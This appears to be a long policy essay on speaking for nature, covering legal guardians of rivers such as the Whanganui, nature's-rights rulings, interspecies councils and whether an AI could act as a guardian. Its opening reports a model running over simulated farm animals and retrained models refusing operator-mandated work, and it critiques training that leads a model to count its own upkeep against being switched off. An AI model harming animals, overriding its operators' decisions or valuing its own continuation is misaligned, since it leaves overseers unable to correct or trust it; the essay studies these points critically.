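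A model also has to follow the general values in its rulebook when it is given instructions for a specific job. The constitution of Sonnet 5's developer mentions animal welfare, but on a simulated farm the model ran over at least 84 percent of the animals when its briefing left out morality. A model may treat a simulation as a game even when told to act as though it were real. Still, the harm was obvious, and the model could have avoided it with little loss.

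One response is to build the concern in more deeply through training. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) retrained five base models with added text about how human welfare, the living world and AI's own upkeep depend on one another. The text gave documented cases but did not state what AI should do for people or nature. In an underwriting task that never named the harm, the retrained models declined proposals that the original models had approved under the operator's mandate. They generally kept declining even when the operator told them to present the project as greener than it was.

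That is much harder to override than a line in a prompt, but the reasons it teaches are troubling. A model that protects ecosystems because its own hardware depends on them has no reason to protect a species that its hardware doesn't need. It also learns to count its own upkeep among the interests at stake, which few people would want in a system they may need to switch off. And if the training had given the model a mistaken idea of what a wetland needs, the operator would find that idea just as hard to override.

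Refusal would also change who decides whether a dam is built. Wockner intends to use Claude to oppose a large dam proposed in the Virgin River watershed in Utah, and the dam's supporters are free to use a language model to argue for it. If developers made their models refuse to help build dams, that would do a lot to protect the river, but it would also give a few software companies a say over Utah's water that no voter or court had given them.

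## Legal guardians for rivers, and whether an AI could be one

Some rivers already have legal guardians who speak for them. These guardians hold an office with powers set by a parliament or court, while a language model that answers as an estuary has no such office.

The idea comes from *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 work by the American law professor Christopher Stone. Stone observed that when someone polluted a stream, only people who used the water or owned land beside it could sue. Judges weighed those people's losses against the polluter's costs, without counting the harm to the fish, and any compensation went to the people. In his example, pollution does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream but only $3,000 to the neighbours. If cleaner equipment cost $5,000 a year, the polluter would save money by paying the neighbours and continuing to pollute. A court order to stop gave the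 stream little more protection, because the neighbours could accept money not to enforce it.

Stone wanted streams to be able to sue in their own name, with judges counting the damage to the stream itself and the money going toward its repair. Lawyers already speak for companies and infants, which cannot speak for themselves, and could do the same for streams. Courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs, and Stone proposed that a friend of a natural object could apply to become its guardian in the same way. He suggested conservation groups such as the Sierra Club. The guardian could inspect the land, monitor pollution, speak at hearings and go to court.

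In a footnote, Stone admitted that somebody would have to watch the guardian. Human beneficiaries of a trust have a selfish reason to notice if the trustee neglects it, but a stream has no such beneficiaries to watch its guardian. He suggested putting guardians under the state's attorney general, who already supervised charities. Another footnote mentions computers as things that might one day have rights, but not as guardians.

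The US Supreme Court was then considering *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a challenge to a Disney ski resort planned for a valley in Sequoia National Forest. The court ruled against the Sierra Club because it had not claimed that the resort would harm its own members. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent. In a passage quoted by National Review, he called for a rule allowing such cases "in the name of the inanimate object about to be despoiled". The Sierra Club instead based its standing on its members, amending its complaint to say that they used the valley. It could not have done this for a valley that nobody visits. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

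### Standing, rights and personhood

*Legal standing* is the right to bring a matter before a court. A *legal right* is a claim that others have to respect, such as a river's right to be free of pollution. *Legal personhood* means being recognised in law as a holder of rights or duties, as a company is. An entity that has one of these often has the others, but not necessarily.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature and lets anyone go to court to enforce them, so a forest there needs no guardian. In Peru, a court recognised the rights of the Marañón River in 2024 and named Indigenous organisations and government bodies as its guardians. But *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos, 2026) reports that the court declined to call the river a "subject of law" because that would have given it duties too. If a river had duties, people could try to sue it after a flood.

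A legislature can make a river a legal person without deciding whether the river has interests of its own. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they can suffer. A legislature might give a river this status to protect a fishery or, as in New Zealand, to settle a very old dispute.

### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's Parliament passed the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Māori tribes, or *iwi*, of the Whanganui had maintained since 1840 that they never willingly gave up their rights in the river. From the 1880s the government removed their eel and lamprey weirs to let steamboats through, and courts convicted people who tried to protect the weirs. Between 1938 and 1962 the iwi fought one of the longest cases in New Zealand's history. They regarded the river as an indivisible whole, but under English law they had to claim the riverbed. The state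 later diverted the headwaters for a hydroelectric scheme without consulting them. The Act records this history and the Crown's apology.

It also makes the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, which includes the tributaries and the river's "physical and metaphysical elements". Two people jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua and act for the river. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and a government minister nominates the other, after each side has invited the other's comments. They then jointly appoint both guardians. The first were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira (Finlayson and Albert 2017, *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*). Keria Ponga later succeeded Turia, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River*.

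The Whanganui Chronicle described the office as representing "neither the Crown nor iwi", and the rules on dismissal support this. Guardians serve three-year terms, and the nominators must agree with each other to remove one early. The government therefore cannot, on its own, dismiss a guardian for opposing a dam.

The guardians must act in the river's interests and protect its "health and well-being", which the Act defines to include environmental, social, cultural and economic well-being. So they could reasonably consider jobs in a riverside town. They also manage a fund for the river and publish an annual report, which goes to parliament. The Auditor-General audits their office.

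The guardians' powers are narrower than the river's status suggests. People don't need the guardians' consent to take water from the river, dam it, divert it or discharge waste into it, although they may need consent to use the riverbed. Existing permits stayed in force, so legal personhood did not restore the river's diverted headwaters. Officials making decisions about the river must take its status into account, but only in ways consistent with the purpose of the law they are applying.

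One safeguard deals with the problem Stone saw in private settlements. New Zealand officials normally disregard a project's effects on anyone who has approved it in writing. For the Whanganui, they must still consider the effects on the river even if its guardians have approved the project, so a weak or careless guardian cannot waive that requirement.

### Where nature's rights have survived in court

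Other countries have reached very different results.

| Natural feature | Source of its rights | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Cedros cloud forest, Ecuador | National constitution, applied by the Constitutional Court in 2021 | The court stopped mining |
| Atrato River, Colombia | Constitutional Court ruling, 2016 | The ruling stands, with limited results |
| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain | Act of parliament, 2022 | The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024 |
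| Ganges and Yamuna, India | State high court ruling, 2017 | The Supreme Court suspended it within four months |
| Lake Erie, United States | City vote in Toledo, Ohio, 2019 | A federal judge struck it down in 2020 |

The rights that lasted came from a national constitution, a national parliament or a country's highest constitutional court. A lower court and a city attempted the two that did not last, and each was trying to govern water that crossed its borders.

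In India, the high court of Uttarakhand made state officials the guardians of the Ganges and Yamuna. The officials did not want the job and could not control most of the Ganges, and the state appealed. *Representing Rights of Nature* (May, Bruce and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ruling did not consider that the Ganges runs on into Bangladesh, which created problems over liability.

Toledo's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights less than five years after toxic algae made the city's tap water unsafe to drink. A farming business sued the next day, fearing liability for its fertiliser, and the judge eventually found the measure too vague to enforce. In an earlier order in the case, which Bustos quotes, the court cited Douglas's dissent but wrote that a district court "is not the appropriate body to take that leap". Bustos reports that no American plaintiff has yet won a case by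 relying on nature's rights.

The Atrato case began when residents sued the Colombian state over illegal mining and the mercury it left in the water. Although the residents had not asked for it, the judges gave the river rights. They also ordered a clean-up and created a commission of guardians from the environment ministry, local communities and other organisations. They left the guardians' powers unclear. An expert panel thought the guardians could join criminal trials and receive compensation, but the ministry disagreed.

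Colombia's Congress could now answer such questions. International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill* (2026) describes a 20-article bill, introduced by August, that would turn the country's separate rulings into a national framework for protecting, restoring and governing rivers.

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also recognised nature's rights, in an advisory opinion on climate change. Bustos describes the court as the first international one to do so. The judges wrote that states must actively protect and restore ecosystems, as well as avoid serious damage to them. National courts in countries such as Colombia, Ecuador and Peru can rely on that reasoning. But an advisory opinion does not order anyone to clean up a particular river, and the United States and Canada have not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

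### Elephants in court

American courts have also refused to treat elephants as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, brought cases using *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that the procedure did not apply to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Colorado's supreme court unanimously rejected a similar case for five zoo elephants in January 2025, holding that an elephant is not a person, however intelligent it may be.

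Most philosophers would find this backwards, because an elephant can suffer and wants things, while it is much less clear that a river has interests. But giving a river rights usually lets existing uses continue, as on the Whanganui, whereas freeing an elephant would threaten zoos and perhaps farms and laboratories. The New York judges openly worried about where such a ruling would lead.

In 2004 a US federal appeals court dismissed a case brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. But the court saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not let animals sue, as companies and ships already can.

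Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in 2022, when it held that nature's rights also protect individual wild animals. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey that a librarian had kept at home for 18 years. She died about a month after officials moved her to a zoo. Under such a ruling, an animal's guardian might have to oppose a forest's guardian, for example over whether to shoot deer.

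### What has changed on the ground

May and colleagues report more than 500 initiatives on nature's rights worldwide by June 2024, but consider most guardianship schemes too new to judge.

Los Cedros is the clearest success. According to research that Bustos cites, mining stopped within a month of the ruling, although compliance with the court's other orders was mixed. The ruling was comparatively easy to enforce because the mining companies needed permits, which the state could withdraw. On the Atrato, the miners were already breaking the law, so a ruling against mining changed little, but the process did involve more local people in managing the river.

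Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the rights of the Colombian Amazon in 2018 and ordered a plan to reduce deforestation. The country's loss of old-growth forest fell by 49 percent between 2022 and 2023, but the government then reported a 40 percent rise in deforestation in the first months of 2024, which it blamed on armed groups and El Niño. These large changes in both directions came years after the ruling, so they are weak evidence of its effect.

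Even after a win in court, it can take another case to enforce the ruling. In 2011 landowners on Ecuador's Vilcabamba River won the country's first case under the new constitution, and the court ordered a clean-up of the damage from road building. They returned to court in 2018, saying the order had not been enforced. The constitution has also not stopped mining and oil extraction from expanding. In 2023, 59 percent of voters chose to stop drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, but drilling was still going on a year later.

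Bustos was a plaintiff in the Amazon case, so she is not hostile to this kind of litigation. Yet she concludes that the plaintiffs in all the cases she reviewed could have won under existing law, such as the human right to a healthy environment. This is a serious challenge because it suggests that the river's rights added little to these rulings. But all those plaintiffs also claimed that the damage had violated their own rights. Stone's argument matters most where a river is harmed far more than anyone living beside it, so such cases would test it better.

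### Guardians with other loyalties

The Atrato's guardians include the environment ministry, part of the government that residents sued for failing to protect the river. The ministry has staff and legal authority that villagers lack, so the guardians could be powerless without it. But as the river's representative, it may have to complain about its own conduct.

Spain's Mar Menor lagoon has a similar problem, because some of its guardians represent the industry they are meant to monitor. The lagoon's law began with a petition with about 600,000 signatures, and it created a committee of representatives, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee. May and colleagues describe the monitoring commission as the lagoon's guardian. The commission has at least 25 members, with two for each of eight towns and the rest representing nine kinds of group, including businesses, fishers, crop farmers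 and livestock farmers. Fertiliser from farms is a major cause of the lagoon's decline. Farmers may accept limits more readily if they helped to set them, but the independent scientists should measure the pollution.

New Zealand separated these roles better. Genesis Energy, which runs the hydroelectric scheme that diverts the Whanganui's headwaters, has one seat on a strategy group of up to 17 members but none in the guardians' office. The company can argue for its own interests without also speaking for the river.

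The most troubling criticism is that nature's rights can work against Indigenous peoples, whose ideas often inspired those rights. The Colombian Amazon ruling did not mention Indigenous land rights, although Indigenous territories cover more than half of the region. According to Bustos, officials used the ruling several times to crack down on small farmers, while large landowners, ranchers and loggers did most of the damage. In Ecuador, authorities have used nature's rights to evict small-scale miners. Such rulings can give the state another reason to remove people from land without giving them a say in what happens to it.

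Supporters reply that courts can weigh a river's rights against human rights, as they already do when two people's rights conflict. They also point out that environmental rulings of every kind are hard to enforce where budgets are small and armed groups control the land. That is a fair answer to the claim that nature's rights are unusually weak, but it is not a reason to prefer them to other environmental protections. Bustos would keep the idea, and she recommends that legislatures, judges and expert commissions define what these rights require and who will implement them.

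Te Urewera, a forested region that New Zealand made a legal person in 2014, is the best counterexample to the concern about Indigenous peoples. A board governs it, and the Tūhoe, the local Māori people, gained a majority of the seats after the first three years. Legal personhood moved control of the land towards them because the law specified who would sit on the board.

### Whether an AI could hold the office

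An AI could not be a guardian of the Whanganui River, however capable it became. A guardian must have the "mana, skills, knowledge, and experience" for the role, and *mana* is roughly the authority a person has in others' eyes. An AI might know more about eels than any human guardian, but the iwi nominate one of the two guardians, and giving that place to an AI would take back part of what they won in the settlement.

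A new law for another river could be written differently, but it would first have to let an AI hold an office. AI systems are not legal persons in New Zealand or the United States, and several American states have passed laws denying personhood to both AI and rivers. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying it to artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same four from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah, where campaigners wanted rights for the Great Salt Lake, barred government entities from recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather or astronomical objects.

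Other measures have dealt with either ecosystems or AI, but not both. Ohio barred ecosystems from suing in its courts in 2019, soon after the Toledo vote, and Florida stopped local governments from granting rights to nature in 2020. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would deny personhood to AI and prevent it from serving as a company director.

None of these laws stops a conservation charity from using AI, and a charity's directors could sign whatever the software recommended. Albania did something similar in 2025, when its prime minister presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister for public procurement, though the official decree made him responsible for it. The duties of a guardian's office matter more than personhood in determining whether the guardian may rely on software this heavily.

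A guardian must act loyally for the ward and avoid conflicts of interest. An AI has no land to sell and no relatives in the mining business, which is an advantage over some human guardians. But the company that runs it can change its instructions and may have other customers. The campaigners who used Claude to comment on a Colorado lake project may face opponents using the same model, whereas a law firm could not normally represent both sides. Separate copies of a model need not share confidential information, but they have the same training, so if the model underestimates how much a dam harms eels, both sides may make the same mistake.

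**Care.** A guardian must also gather the relevant facts and judge them sensibly. Software can read every permit application and sensor record, which few human guardians have time to do, but it can easily end up relying on bad data. *Giving rivers a voice* (Dahnoun, 2026) describes volunteer "guardians" in Bristol learning to test a tributary of the River Avon for phosphate. Bristol and twelve other local authorities have adopted a charter recognising the Avon's rights, though it is only a declaration. A scientist training the volunteers told Dahnoun that the Environment Agency had cut back its testing and that water companies' own figures had repeatedly proved inaccurate. An AI that relied on those figures could conclude that a polluted river was healthy, so a careful guardian would have someone test the water independently.

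**Liability.** Software owns nothing, so a court cannot make it pay for a mistake. Legal scholar Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asks whether an AI could serve as a trustee and suggests that insurance could cover the losses. Deciding whether an AI guardian is at fault may be harder than covering losses. The Whanganui's guardians are not personally liable if they act in good faith. A court can consider whether a human guardian honestly meant to help the river, but there is no settled way to apply that test to a program. A law allowing AI guardians would need another standard, such as whether the people running the system had tested it properly and acted on the results.

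**Removal.** Switching off an AI is easier than dismissing a person, which is useful if the AI goes wrong. But it also makes the guardian less independent, because whoever controls the servers can remove it the day before a hearing. As with the Felixer, each update could also change how the system decides, so a developer could in effect replace a river's guardian without anyone appointing the new one. The nominators could insist on approving each update, but then the river might have to rely on an outdated model while a dam company used the latest one.

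**Explanation to a court.** A judge can question a human guardian under oath and compare the answers with notes made at the time. A language model will always produce a reason when asked, but it may not be the reason for the original decision. Courts could get better evidence by changing one fact and rerunning the model's decision, as researchers could with the Tagus assistant, which is impossible with a human guardian. The operator must have kept the same version of the model and everything it was given. Even then, a rerun can show what affected the decision but not whether it was right.

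### An adviser or a replacement

The Whanganui's guardians can refer questions and give tasks to a small advisory group, but the Act forbids them to delegate any decision to it. The same rule would suit an AI. It could watch the water monitors overnight, find the relevant pages in a permit application and draft a submission, while the guardians decided whether to sue, settle or spend the river's money. Stone's list of a guardian's jobs included monitoring pollution and checking on those who monitor it, which is repetitive work that software can do well.

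Guardians can easily delegate decisions to an AI without meaning to, even when a rule forbids it. If they have one day a week for the river and hundreds of pages to read, they may approve whatever the software drafts. On important decisions, they could write down their own view before reading the AI's advice, and publish how often their decisions differ from that advice.

There is a case for letting an AI act alone in emergencies. If sensors showed oxygen levels in a river collapsing at three in the morning, it could order a factory to stop discharging until a human guardian had looked at the evidence. The factory would lose a few hours of work if the stop was needless, while a delay could kill most of the fish. New Zealand already lets one guardian act alone when the other is unavailable, and requires that guardian to report the action afterwards.

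The strongest argument for replacing human guardians entirely with AI is that most rivers have no guardian, and a mediocre one might be better than none. It would also be cheap. But a government could appoint an AI guardian for show, record its objections and build a dam anyway. The Atrato already had human guardians and a ruling from Colombia's Constitutional Court. With an AI, the guardians could have learned sooner where the miners were digging, but someone would still have had to go there and stop them.

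## Who sets the trade-offs: the cases compared

Every system described so far needed a target and a limit on what people would give up to reach it. The table compares where the target and limit came from. "Can object" applies only to those who had a way to change the result.

| Case | Who chose the target | Measure | Human interests traded against it | Who can object | Who bears the cost of error |
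| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia River dams | A federal judge | Water spilled, reservoir levels | Electricity, navigation | Parties to the lawsuit | Salmon, electricity customers |
| Otter and abalone model | Researchers | Otter numbers, abalone density | None in the original reward | Other researchers | Nobody yet, as it is a simulation |
| CAPTAIN's Madagascar test | Researchers | Share of each tree species' range in reserves | Land costs, based on disturbance | Other researchers | Species and residents, if anyone adopted the plan |
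| Felixer | Conservation agencies, the manufacturer | Whether a passing animal resembles a cat or fox | Cost of control, safety of pets | Regulators, ethics committees | Misidentified animals, prey of the cats it misses |
| IdentiFlight at Cattle Hill | The wind farm's operator | Eagles' positions, carcasses | Electricity | Regulators, the landowner | Eagles, other birds, bats |
| DeepThermal | Engineers, plant owners | Fuel efficiency, nitrogen oxides | Power supply, fuel costs | Plant managers | People and forests downwind |
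| Solar geoengineering algorithms | Climate modellers | Mainly temperature and rainfall | None directly | Other researchers | People and ecosystems everywhere, if anyone used them |
| Gorilla wallets | Tehanu, with a language model's ranking | Completed jobs | Other uses of conservation money | Tehanu, as trustee | Gorillas, local workers |
| Tagus assistant | Researchers | Participants' choices and reasons | The site of a fictional campus | Participants | Nobody, as the campus was fictional |
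| Whanganui guardians | Parliament and the iwi | No single measure | Hydropower and other existing uses | The iwi and the government | The river, the iwi |

The people who built or ran the systems set most of the targets. The targets for the Columbia and the Whanganui instead came out of decades of legal dispute, and people who dislike them know which court or minister to approach. Someone who disagrees with CAPTAIN's cost figures can publish a paper but has no comparable authority to appeal to.

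The human interests in the calculations were mostly ones that somebody already meters or bills, such as electricity. Gathering, grazing and fishing for food were usually missing because nobody had figures for them, and fish were missing for much the same reason. Poor people who live off the land can be left out along with the wildlife, so it is a mistake to picture these systems as weighing nature against humanity.

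Errors also tend to harm parties that cannot object. Cattle Hill does better than most because searchers count dead birds, including species the cameras ignore.

### Five sources of values

Scientists and engineers usually set the trade-offs, and the best argument for them is that they know what each choice would do. The Planetary Democrats' *Political Representation of Nature* (2024), a policy paper from a German political association, argues that people already know enough to protect nature effectively, for example that felling a forest or discharging toxins into a river is against nature's interests. The toxins are an easy case, but a forest's other plants may need some pines to be felled. Brown, in *Speaking for Nature*, warns that experts who claim to know nature's objective interests leave no room for compromise, so other people reject their demands and the experts become one more interest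 group. Scientists can reply that they only work out the options and their costs, as researchers did for Akosombo. This is a good answer, but it leaves the choice of values to somebody else.

People who live near an ecosystem know it and have to live with what is decided about it. *Designing sea bass fishing policy with lived experience and participation* describes how Policy Lab, a British government unit, helped to design a fishery plan around fishers' experience. But fishers also profit from the fish, so they have good reason to want bass next year and less reason to care about a seabird that eats bass. Their best reply is that outsiders have interests too, and seldom bear the consequences of being wrong. People also dispute who can legitimately speak for nature. *The Future of the Witness* quotes a writer, Green, who calls the right to advocate for nature in South Africa "profoundly racialized".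 Racist classifications there treated some people as closer to nature and denied them a voice, so appointing a spokesperson for wildlife without consulting them would deny them a voice again.

Voters can remove a legislature that gets the trade-off wrong, which is the strongest argument for letting it decide. Eckersley, in *Ecological democracy and the rise and decline of liberal democracy*, objects that politicians answer only to their own electorates, usually every three to five years, within borders that rarely match ecological ones. But parliaments did pass the Whanganui and Mar Menor laws, and voters may be willing to go further. Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries and found that 60 percent wanted animals to take part in democracy in some way. That figure combines support for very different proposals,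 including direct voting by animals, advisory roles and human proxies, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

Economists can instead ask what people would pay. This makes people compare a forest with other things they want and, unlike a vote, measures how strongly they feel. But willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Suppose 1,000 city households would each pay $20 to close a pasture and make it a reserve, and 50 herding families would each pay at most $100 to keep using it. The reserve wins, $20,000 to $5,000. If economists instead ask how much the herders would accept to leave, and each family says $2,000, the herders win, $100,000 to $20,000, even though the pasture matters to them no more than before. Economists can correct for this by asking for compensation figures or by giving poor households' dollars more weight. Either correction is reasonable, but choosing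 it means deciding who has the better claim to the pasture, which the survey can't determine.

England has put a price on some ecological harm without asking what people would pay to prevent it. LCNR (2026), a nature recovery research centre at Oxford, describes a levy that developers can pay to discharge specific environmental obligations. Natural England, a government agency, then plans conservation work that must leave the affected feature, such as the great crested newt, better off overall. The species may therefore benefit even if the newts in a particular pond lose it to a housing estate.

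An appointed proxy is the only one of the five whose whole job is to put the nonhuman party first. The political theorist John Dryzek worries that guardians could downgrade nature to one more set of interests, divided among separate natural objects, according to Autoportret's *Democracy, nature and utopia*. A proxy for otters might indeed fight a proxy for reeds and neglect the river as a whole. Even so, having nature represented as one interest among many is better than not having it represented at all. A more serious problem is that the nonhuman party cannot dismiss a bad proxy.

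### Representing those who cannot vote

Voters *authorise* a representative by electing them and hold them *accountable* by voting again. O'Neill (2001) observes in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* that nonhumans and future generations can do neither.

Robert Goodin's solution, as Brown summarises it, is for people to work out what nonhumans need, adopt those interests as their own and act on them. Voters and ministers can do this without a new institution, but nobody can check whether they have. For example, a fisher who votes for more salmon may be doing so for the salmon's sake or to have more to eat.

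Robyn Eckersley would supplement the usual democratic rule, which gives a say to people who are subject to a law, with an *all-affected principle*. Everyone who might suffer from an ecological risk would take part in the decision or have somebody to represent them. If a country dams a river, for example, people and fish across the border may lose their water even though they aren't subject to its laws. At a minimum, the principle would apply to serious and irreversible harm. Eckersley accepts that representing other species breaks the link between authorisation and accountability, but thinks that giving up on the attempt would leave them with no representation at all.

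Political liberals object that the state should be neutral between ideas of the good life, and that a healthy river is one good among many. Eckersley answers that democratic procedures were never neutral, since every voting system and electoral boundary favours somebody, and that ecological rules can remain open to revision. Her first argument doesn't show that the rules should favour rivers. The second is stronger, because a rule that voters can later change restricts them much less than a permanent one.

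In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose different political relationships with different groups of animals. Domesticated animals would be citizens, because people brought them into human society. Wild animals would belong to sovereign communities with a right to their territory. Animals such as pigeons and urban foxes, which live among people without belonging to anyone, would be "denizens", with a secure right to stay but fewer claims on their neighbours. A cow could be a citizen without being able to read a bill, because she can show where she wants to go and someone who knows her can act on that. Donaldson and Kymlicka base this idea on how people with severe intellectual disabilities take part in society through those they trust.

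That gives domesticated animals a little of what O'Neill says is missing, because a cow, for example, can refuse to enter a barn. It does nothing for a river moss and little for a wild salmon, whose main political claim under the theory is to be left with a river it can live in.

Brown borrows a more general solution from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. If something cannot authorise its own representative, somebody else can authorise one for it, which Hobbes called representation "by fiction". Other people can also judge how well the representative performs. On this account, the Whanganui's guardians act for the river on the authority of the iwi and the Crown, and they answer to people. This describes guardianship more accurately than saying that the river has a voice, and it shows whom to turn to when a guardian fails.

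The practical question is who should do the authorising. The Planetary Democrats would have environmental organisations nominate two European commissioners from outside their own membership, one for ecosystems and one for "natural beings". The European Parliament would question the candidates and elect them for a single term. This stops commissioners from courting whoever could reappoint them, but it also removes a reward for doing the job well. People in a farming region would reasonably ask why campaigners should choose the shortlist. Having farmers and environmental groups nominate jointly, as the iwi and the government do for the Whanganui, would be slower but easier to defend.

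The Australian Earth Laws Alliance mentions an institutional watchdog that would scrutinise proxies to hold them accountable. Like the gorillas' trustee, the watchdog would need the power to dismiss proxies.

### What interspecies councils have done

Some groups have tried representing other species without AI. On 6 September 2026, more than 150 people met on a floating wooden platform in a Berlin wetland for the Spree Species Council. Berlin University Alliance's *Multispecies Assembly* (2026) explains that the artists' group Club Real worked with scientists to list species living in the River Spree. Anyone could register for free, without prior knowledge, and would then help choose which of four initiatives had the greatest potential for the river.

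According to Atmos' *What Happens When an Otter, a Crab, and a Damselfly Get a Vote?* (2026), each participant received an envelope describing the life of the species they would represent. The magazine's reporter was assigned a water moss. Participants representing six species made their case at a lectern. The otter asked for more room for the river to spread over its floodplains, and two bacteria raised the issue of groundwater pumping for mining south of Berlin.

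The organisers billed the event as a participatory performance, so its vote did not bind the river's managers. People who volunteer to represent a mussel for an afternoon are unlikely to resemble the farmers and mine workers who would lose out under a different water policy. The council could show which conflicts arise when more parties are represented, but not whether those conflicts would be resolved differently if jobs were at stake.

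How species are listed affects the vote. If each species has one vote, algae have the majority in a river with 20 kinds of fish and 60 kinds of algae, even if a biologist could as easily have grouped the algae into six kinds. Club Real's longer-running project, Organisms Democracy, draws species by lot from seven groups of organisms and adds newly arrived species, according to World Design Capital 2026's *Vortrag* (2026). Drawing lots prevents organisers from picking favourites, but they still have to choose the seven groups. The Planetary Democrats' proposed expert group for the EU has two members for each of eight categories, so rocks would get as many members as animals.

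Organisms Democracy does have a place to govern, an overgrown urban forest in Berlin. Ballhaus Ost's *9. Parlament der Organismendemokratie* (2026) announced the June session of the parliament that decides on the forest's future. Organisms Democracy also has a court, where people publicly evaluate the parliament's work and can sue on behalf of further species, according to Berliner Ratschlag für Demokratie (2024). The city's culture department gave the association €22,734 in 2020 and €37,059 in 2022, but planned no further funding as of May 2026, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Förderung der Organismendemokratie* (2026).

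British councils have been closer to government. In April 2023, 24 people with professional or community ties to London's River Roding spoke for species such as the reed warbler. In the week afterwards, almost all still reported a change in how they felt about nature, themselves or the world, according to Policy Lab's *Using experimental methods to reimagine decision-making for the freshwater system, post 2043* (2024). Policy Lab was evaluating its own event, and it says the ideas may or may not influence decisions in the long term.

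Two years later, the campaign group Foodrise held a council in which 35 people representing beings from oak to earthworm wrote a response to the government's plans for land use in England. Foodrise's *More Than Human* (2025) describes their demands, including a move from land ownership to responsibility and from governing nature to partnership with it. Foodrise had heard that the response stood out to civil servants, but in August 2025 it did not know whether the response would change the plans. The demands also sound like the views of people who would attend such a council, since the representatives agreed about property law even when the beings they spoke for had conflicting interests, as pigs and the earthworms they eat do.

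The most useful findings came from people who went outside. *Volunteers became salmon, deer and earthworms* (Eveleigh, 2026) describes 18 volunteers who learned about the bodies and senses of five animals before exploring the land around the River Tone in Somerset. Vibrations from a farm generator overwhelmed a soil ecologist playing an earthworm. A volunteer playing a deer noticed that an earthwork had changed the smells she was using to find her way. The organisers published the risks in an online database, and residents have planned a 30-year campaign for the river.

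The councils can raise questions that a biologist can test and that might not have occurred to anyone working at a desk, such as whether generators drive earthworms away. They don't teach anyone what an earthworm feels. They have been better at raising testable questions, and at getting people interested in a river, than at changing policy.

### Three designs for one marsh

Suppose 200 poor families fish and graze cattle in a marsh where 40 pairs of cranes breed. A company wants to drain part of it for rice, and some conservationists want a strict reserve. The figures are invented.

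| Plan | Company's yearly profit | Families' yearly income from the marsh | Crane pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drain 600 hectares | $3 million | $100,000 | 10 |
| Drain 200 hectares | $1 million | $300,000 | 35 |
| Leave it as it is | 0 | $400,000 | 40 |
| Strict reserve, no grazing or fishing | 0 | 0 | 50 |

**Weights.** Planners could add up the money and assign each pair of cranes a fixed dollar value. Below $72,000 a pair, draining 600 hectares scores highest. Between $72,000 and about $87,000, draining 200 hectares does, and above that the strict reserve does. Leaving the marsh alone, which is best for the families, doesn't score highest at any crane value. At $100,000 a pair, it would do so only if planners counted a dollar of the families' income as more than five dollars of the company's. Planners would have to think of adding that weight, but it is quite defensible, since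 $2,000 a year may be most of what a family has.

A *floor* rules out any plan that leaves a party below a set level. If the law required at least 30 pairs of cranes, the company could not drain 600 hectares. The most profitable plan left would be to drain 200, which would cost each family $500 a year. If the law required 45 pairs, only the strict reserve would meet the floor, and the families would lose everything. The company would lose more money than the families would, but it could invest elsewhere, while they might have no other way to make a living.

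The families could also have a floor of $1,800 each. With the crane floor at 30, the company would have to leave the marsh alone or pay each family the missing $300, which would take $60,000 out of a $1 million profit. With the crane floor at 45, the company would earn nothing and the government would have to provide $360,000 a year. If it refused, no plan would meet both floors. A floor therefore protects poor people only if it is set for them and somebody can pay for it.

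**Delay or veto.** If a proxy for the cranes could veto drainage, the marsh would stay as it is and the families would keep their livelihood. No weight on cranes could produce that result. But the proxy might also bargain with its veto, letting the company drain 200 hectares in return for a grazing ban on the rest. The families would then lose their grazing through a deal they had no part in, unless they had a veto too.

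Vetoes protect the status quo. If the company had drained the marsh ten years ago, a company veto would block its restoration. The Planetary Democrats complain that nearly 200 national vetoes make UN environmental negotiations slow or impossible. Yet under their own plan for a European "Nature Parliament", a law affecting both people and other species, as almost any law about farming or fishing does, would fail if that body and the existing parliament could not agree.

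A power to delay does less damage than a power to forbid when a proxy is wrong. It could force a legislature to look at new evidence and vote again, while leaving the final decision with people whom voters can remove. Kerry Whiteside, whom Brown also discusses, wants deliberative bodies that can make legislatures revise or withdraw environmentally unfit proposals. Brown replies that Whiteside does not explain what would make such bodies legitimate. A time limit on their power to block proposals partly answers this objection, because a body that can only delay needs less authority than one that can forbid.

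Delay is still hard on people with urgent needs. A company can often borrow to get through a year's delay, but a family that needs permission to repair a flooded well cannot go a year without water. For the marsh, the best arrangement would probably give the cranes' proxy the power to delay large projects and the families the right to refuse any loss of their access. If these were the last cranes of their kind, a floor would also be justified, paid for with public money.

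### When an AI proxy looks neutral

Everyone at the Spree council could see that a person was speaking for the otter. An AI proxy's recommendation for the marsh might arrive as a report with sources and decimal places, and look like a measurement. The choice to value a pair of cranes at $87,000 would be somewhere in the proxy's settings, where readers could easily miss it.

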